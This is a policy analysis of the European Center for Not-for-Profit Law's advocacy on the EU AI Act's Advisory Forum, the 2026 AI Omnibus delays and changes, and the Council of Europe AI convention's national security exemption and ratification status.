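The Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board, is the only body where the Act guarantees civil society a place. ECNL's 2024 report called for members with expertise in fundamental rights and as many seats for civil society as for other groups. ECNL expected applications that autumn, but the Commission's call did not close until September 2025. By April 2026 the Commission had still not announced the members, and ECNL coordinated a protest letter from 30 organisations and five individuals, which Statewatch published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay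 and limited transparency*. The signatories complained that the AI Office and the AI Board were discussing the prohibitions and the high-risk categories largely between themselves, which favoured groups with contacts in Brussels.

The Commission appointed the Forum on 1 June 2026, and FRA (2026) gave 19 June as the date of the first meeting. The Forum has 174 appointed members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, and five permanent members, including FRA. Karolina Iwańska of ECNL is a member. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that 36 of the 174, or 21%, represent registered non-profits, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest.

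That figure is at best a rough guide, because trade associations can also register as non-profits and some academics work on rights. It also does not prove that the Forum breaks the Act's rule on balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, because academics can count as non-commercial. In July 2026 the Forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. It has 174 members, so much of its influence will probably depend on who runs the working groups and drafts the advice.

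### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and negotiators agreed to it on 7 May 2026, before the Forum existed to advise on it. The Parliament and the Council signed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

ECNL objected to the procedure as well as the content. In its May 2026 analysis, it accused the Commission of inviting mainly companies to its preparatory meetings and of failing to examine the effects on fundamental rights.

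The most important change is the delay. Rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as policing, benefits and recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, which is 16 months later (ECNL counted 15). Rules for AI in regulated products move to August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that applying the rules on time would have raised costs without good reason.

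ECNL does not answer this argument in its analysis, although there is a good answer. The lack of standards mostly affects providers, who need them to design and test their products. A deployer such as a police force does not need a technical standard to assign trained staff to supervise its software, yet the Omnibus postpones deployers' duties too. The 2024 report also pointed out that the Commission could write its own specifications where the standards were inadequate.

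ECNL warned that providers would rush products to market before the new date, because the Act exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly. The final text strengthens this concern, because a company that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. ECNL did not mention that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A police force or benefits office could use an old system for almost three years after the rules start, while a private employer could use one indefinitely.

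Many businesses wanted more relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause and simpler rules. To them the Act still overregulates, because the Omnibus postpones most high-risk duties without removing them. Their complaint is strongest where a company must meet a requirement before anyone has settled how to measure compliance, but it is a poor argument against basic duties for public bodies that decide on people's benefits or asylum claims.

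The other changes that ECNL criticised are less serious:

- **AI literacy:** Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI instead of ensuring a sufficient level. The lawmakers wanted to spare smaller firms a burden. ECNL fears that staff will be less able to challenge the software, but the old duty required only best efforts, and deployers of high-risk systems must still give oversight to competent, trained people once those rules apply.
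- **Sensitive data:** The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this to deployers and to other AI systems. ECNL sees a threat to privacy, and more organisations will indeed handle such data. But a benefits office may need data on ethnicity to discover that its software wrongly flags one group more often. The old safeguards remain, including strict necessity and deletion afterwards.
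- **Industrial AI:** Machinery moves out of most of the Act and under its own safety law. ECNL doubted that existing law was sufficient, but the Commission must add requirements that reflect the Act's high-risk rules by August 2028.

ECNL also left out a change that made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus prohibits AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that foreseeably produce such content and lack reasonable safeguards.

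The Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register self-exemptions, which ECNL called the Commission's most dangerous proposal. The Parliament and the Council kept the duty but reduced it. Providers must still register the system, its purpose and the condition they rely on for the exemption, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The lawmakers described this as a more proportionate burden. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

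This saves providers very little, since they must write the assessment anyway, and it considerably weakens outside checking. An association could see that the provider of the asylum software claims it does only "preparatory" work, but not why the provider thinks so or whether the software is available in the association's own country. This makes the comparison between countries that ECNL planned in 2024 much harder.

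A second proposal, the Data Omnibus, could widen the loophole. It would narrow the legal definition of personal data, on which the Act's definition of profiling depends. ECNL warned that a developer could then claim that its data are not personal, that its system therefore does not profile anyone, and that it may exempt itself. Negotiations on the proposal were still ongoing in May 2026.

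## What did ECNL seek in the Council of Europe convention, and what came of it?

ECNL had a formal place in the negotiations on the Framework Convention, but not in those on the AI Act. It sat in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) as the expert for the Conference of International NGOs (CINGO), which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. ECNL could speak there but not vote, and governments settled the most disputed clauses in meetings it could not attend.

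### What an observer could do

The CAI met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. Observers could attend its plenary meetings, submit written comments on drafts and speak in defence of their proposals. A separate group, open only to potential parties to the treaty, did the drafting. Ævarsdóttir (2024) reported in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this group decided the final compromises on the treaty's scope too late for the plenary to analyse them. She followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians, and could not enter the drafting group either.

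*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) is a study for the Global Public Policy Institute based partly on seven interviews. It reports that the governments kept civil society out of the drafting group because they wanted to work quickly and speak candidly, and because earlier negotiating positions had leaked. The European Commission at first favoured admitting civil society, but gave way when some EU member states sided with the UK and the US. The drafting group's papers were confidential, so observers could not ask their own members for comments. Observers also had little time to study the drafts the CAI did circulate, and often repeated their written comments in the plenary to make sure delegates had noticed them.

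CINGO had seen the risk in 2021, when the CAI's predecessor finished its work. In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, issued at the time, CINGO and three other groups regretted that many governments wanted a narrower treaty and asked for formal and informal access to the negotiations.

### The statements of 2023 and 2024

In January 2023 CINGO and other observers called for a broad scope, a broad definition of AI and meaningful participation, especially for organisations representing marginalised groups. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) summarises that appeal and presents the next one, of 4 July 2023. CINGO signed the July statement with ten other organisations, and ECNL endorsed it in its own name. The full text, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention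 on AI* (2023), contains eight demands, which ECNL condensed into four:

- a binding treaty with a broad definition of AI and no blanket exemptions for defence or national security;
- compulsory, public assessments of how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for systems that public bodies use and others that pose a high risk;
- clear criteria for prohibiting unacceptable systems;
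- effective redress, with independent oversight and enforcement.

The demand for assessments was more modest than ECNL's proposal of 2021, which would have covered every AI system.

ECNL then concentrated on national security. In an August 2023 blog post, Fanucci and Catherine Connolly of the campaign Stop Killer Robots opposed a blanket national security exemption from either the AI Act or the treaty. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023) summarises the post. CINGO's legal paper, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, followed in September. It names no author, but ECNL probably wrote it, since ECNL represented CINGO in the CAI and published the paper on its own website. According to ECNL, seven other observers endorsed the paper, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch.

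The last appeal before the final plenary was AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March. It demanded only that the treaty cover companies and public bodies equally and that it contain no blanket exemption for national security and defence. About 90 organisations signed, including ECNL, CINGO and EUROMIL, a federation of military associations and trade unions. ECNL also helped collect the signatures.

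### The argument about national security

CINGO's paper starts from the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which every member state of the Council of Europe must ratify. The argument has four steps:

1. The ECHR accepts national security as a reason for restricting certain rights, including privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly.
2. Any such restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.
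3. National authorities have some latitude in judging this, which lawyers call the "margin of appreciation", but the latitude is not a blanket exception. CINGO cites the European Court of Human Rights in *Handyside v UK* (1976).
4. The Framework Convention applies the same rights to AI, so it should treat national security in the same way.

CINGO offered the negotiators two ways to do this. They could leave national security out of the text, so that courts would weigh it against people's rights under existing treaties. Or they could name it as a legitimate ground for restricting those rights, subject to the usual tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

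In the paper, CINGO also responded to the argument that the new treaty could exempt security uses because the ECHR, as the general law, would still apply to them. It replied that the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico were taking part in the negotiations and are not bound by the ECHR. This reply is only partly convincing, because all five have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which CINGO cites as setting a similar test, though no international court enforces it.

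The case for the exemption is partly right for European states, because the ECHR binds their intelligence services anyway. But the exemption removes the new treaty's practical duties, such as assessing a system's effects, documenting its use and giving affected people enough information to contest a decision. The loss of these duties is a better argument against the exemption than inconsistency with the ECHR, and Fanucci and Connolly came close to making it when they called for impact assessments of security systems before and during use.

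Governments have also invoked national security for software that has little to do with it. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026), an article by two ECNL staff members, gives two examples. Serbia refused to let its own equality commissioner examine an algorithm used in social services. Spain refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who receives help with electricity bills. The organisation Civio requested the code in 2018 and took the case to court, and Spain's Supreme Court ordered disclosure in 2025. The Spanish case shows that courts can reject a weak security claim without a new treaty, but also that an applicant may need a lawyer and have to wait seven years.

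### Who wanted the exemption?

The main resistance to CINGO's position came from the EU. Hoxtell reports that the Commission had no mandate from the member states to negotiate on national security, which they regard as their own responsibility. The US wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services. ECNL was therefore closer to the US position on national security, but closer to the EU's on private companies.

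ECNL has argued that the AI Act's national security exemption was the deciding factor in securing the treaty's. Hoxtell's account largely supports this. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not mention national security. The member states demanded the wider exclusion, and once they had obtained it, the Commission's position on the treaty was settled too. But both exemptions arose because the same governments wanted to keep control of security policy, and they might well have insisted on one in the treaty even if the AI Act had not contained one.

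### What the final text requires

Under Article 3, as reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts", and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". A party can change its declaration at any time.

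This was a compromise with the US, which had refused binding rules for private companies. The Commission had wanted to cover companies by default and let individual states opt out. The open letter's warning of a "free pass" for companies overstates the result. According to a draft of the official Explanatory Report, as quoted by Ævarsdóttir, merely acknowledging the risks is not enough, and a party must take legislative, administrative or other measures. But each government chooses its own measures, so a multinational company may face quite different rules from one party to the next.

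A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This exemption is broader than the AI Act's because it lacks the word "exclusively". It also applies whatever kind of organisation carries out the activity, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). The exemption is optional, so a government may still apply the treaty to its security services. The treaty covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it does not cover national defence at all.

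The other July 2023 demands fared unevenly:

| Demand | Final treaty |
|---|---|
| Compulsory impact assessments | Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, graded by severity |
| Public results and a register of systems | Documentation, but no general duty to publish it and no register |
| Criteria for prohibitions | Each party assesses whether to ban uses that it considers incompatible with human rights |
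| Effective redress | A way to complain and enough information to contest a decision; remedies as far as existing obligations require them |
| Independent oversight | Independent national bodies; at international level, a conference of the governments that have joined |
| Rights stated as rights | Equality and privacy appear among the "principles" |

The convention's clause on prohibitions is weak, but the July statement had not asked for much more. Under a heading about clear criteria, the statement asked each party to provide for a ban where "considered appropriate and necessary", without specifying who would decide. The convention is stronger on national oversight. It requires supervisory bodies to be independent and to have the powers, expertise and resources they need, which is close to what the statement requested.

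### The verdict and the late amendments

ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (June 2024) compared the treaty to an empty eggshell. ECNL objected to the security exemption, the lack of a principle on health and the environment, and vague wording such as "seek to ensure". It also complained that negotiators had "blatantly ignored" every call to do better.

The complaint about wording is sound for some articles but not for the whole treaty. Parties must only "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, but on human rights Article 4 requires measures "to ensure" consistency with existing obligations. Ævarsdóttir saw no reason for the difference. The text also became weaker during the negotiations. Drafts published in January and December 2023 contained an article on health and the environment and a reference to human review of decisions, and earlier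 versions protected whistleblowers, but none of these remain in the final articles. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly analysis, likewise concludes from the negotiating documents that the level of protection fell.

The Parliamentary Assembly tried to restore some of it. Ævarsdóttir's report of April 2024 proposed eleven changes. One would have replaced the security exemption with a right to restrict the treaty's application where "necessary" to protect national security or defence, much as CINGO had suggested. Others would have brought back health, the environment, human review and protection for whistleblowers. The report also proposed requiring parties to set up mechanisms for banning incompatible uses. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on companies, so instead of proposing equal treatment, she asked member states to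 apply the treaty fully to companies voluntarily.

None of the eleven changes appears in the treaty's articles. The Assembly received the text on 20 March, after negotiations had ended. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 17 May. Accepting an amendment would have meant going back to every state that had agreed to the draft.

### Did ECNL influence the treaty?

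ECNL's claim that the negotiators ignored every call is hard to reconcile with Hoxtell's study, which credits civil society with some successes. These include the impact assessments in Article 16, wording on the environment in the Explanatory Report, and a clause added to the security exemption. Under that clause, states exempt their security activities "with the understanding" that these comply with international human rights law.

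The evidence for these successes is thin. Hoxtell's main source is an interview with a civil-society representative, who had a reason to report results. A government participant also told Hoxtell that civil society had affected both the treaty and the Explanatory Report, but governments that had closed the drafting group had their own reason to describe the process as open. Neither account singles out ECNL. The idea of impact assessments also predates these statements.

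The clause on human rights law is also a small gain. States already had those obligations, and Ævarsdóttir pointed out that the clause does not change the nature of the exemption. At most, the clause stops a government from presenting the treaty as permission to ignore human rights. Under Article 24, parties must report on how they deal with public bodies and companies, but not on what they exempt for national security.

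CINGO's influence is easier to see in the Assembly's proposals. CINGO asked Ævarsdóttir for a necessity test on national security, a provision on health and the environment, and firmer wording. She proposed amendments on the first two and agreed with much of the third. But CINGO was not her only source. She had submitted drafting proposals throughout the negotiations, and she took part of her security clause from an option in the December 2023 draft. That option also shows that CINGO's preferred solution was still under consideration three months before the negotiations ended.

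### A weaker treaty for more countries?

The main defence of the final text is that a stricter one would have attracted fewer countries. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, considered broad membership more important than ambitious obligations. A weaker treaty made little difference to their own rules, because the AI Act already bound them. Their precedent was the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which countries well beyond Europe have joined. Members can also expand a modest treaty later by amending it or adding further agreements.

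The argument is reasonable, but it depends on those countries joining. By October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's official Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including five states from outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the five had ratified the convention. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to accommodate the United States, which will probably not be bound by them soon. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

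The EU is the only signatory to have ratified. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions, on 11 March, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027 because of a waiting period.

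According to the Dutch record, the UK and Norway have only signed the treaty, and France has not signed separately from the EU. Some websites report otherwise. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the UK, France and Norway.

### The EU's declaration

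When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the main obligations to private companies by implementing the AI Act. Formally, this is what ECNL and the Assembly had asked governments to do. Norway also chose to apply the obligations to companies, without tying this to a particular law, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". Coverage is therefore already uneven, as ECNL had feared.

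The EU's choice carries the AI Act's gaps into its implementation of the treaty. Most of the Act's duties apply only to a list of high-risk uses, while the treaty's duty to manage risks is not limited in this way. The EU also ratified eight days after its negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027. If the treaty took effect in April 2027, the EU would depend for eight months on rules that did not yet apply. Other EU law, such as data protection, would fill part of the gap, and the declaration allows for this.

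The treaty will therefore probably add little for people inside the EU, at least at first. It could matter more in the 15 other European states that have signed it, most of which have no equivalent of the AI Act. Serbia, where the government withheld the social services algorithm, has not signed it.

### Later work

In 2024, ECNL promised to monitor how states carried out the treaty. The treaty is not in force, so there has been little to monitor, and ECNL's most substantial later work at the Council of Europe is on a handbook on human rights and AI for public authorities. According to ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation*, ECNL again represented CINGO and contributed to the chapter on law enforcement and public security, and the adopted handbook includes its recommendations.

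ECNL certainly took part. A Council of Europe (2025) compilation of comments on one draft contains about 13 pages from CINGO, and the drafting group's report confirms that the group considered proposals from participants and observers as well as governments. These documents do not establish which of ECNL's recommendations survived. The handbook still suits ECNL's purpose because it explains how the ECHR applies to AI in public services, and the ECHR has no blanket exemption for national security. The handbook creates no new obligations, so a security service can disregard its advice and choose not to assess its systems, but it is still bound by the ECHR.
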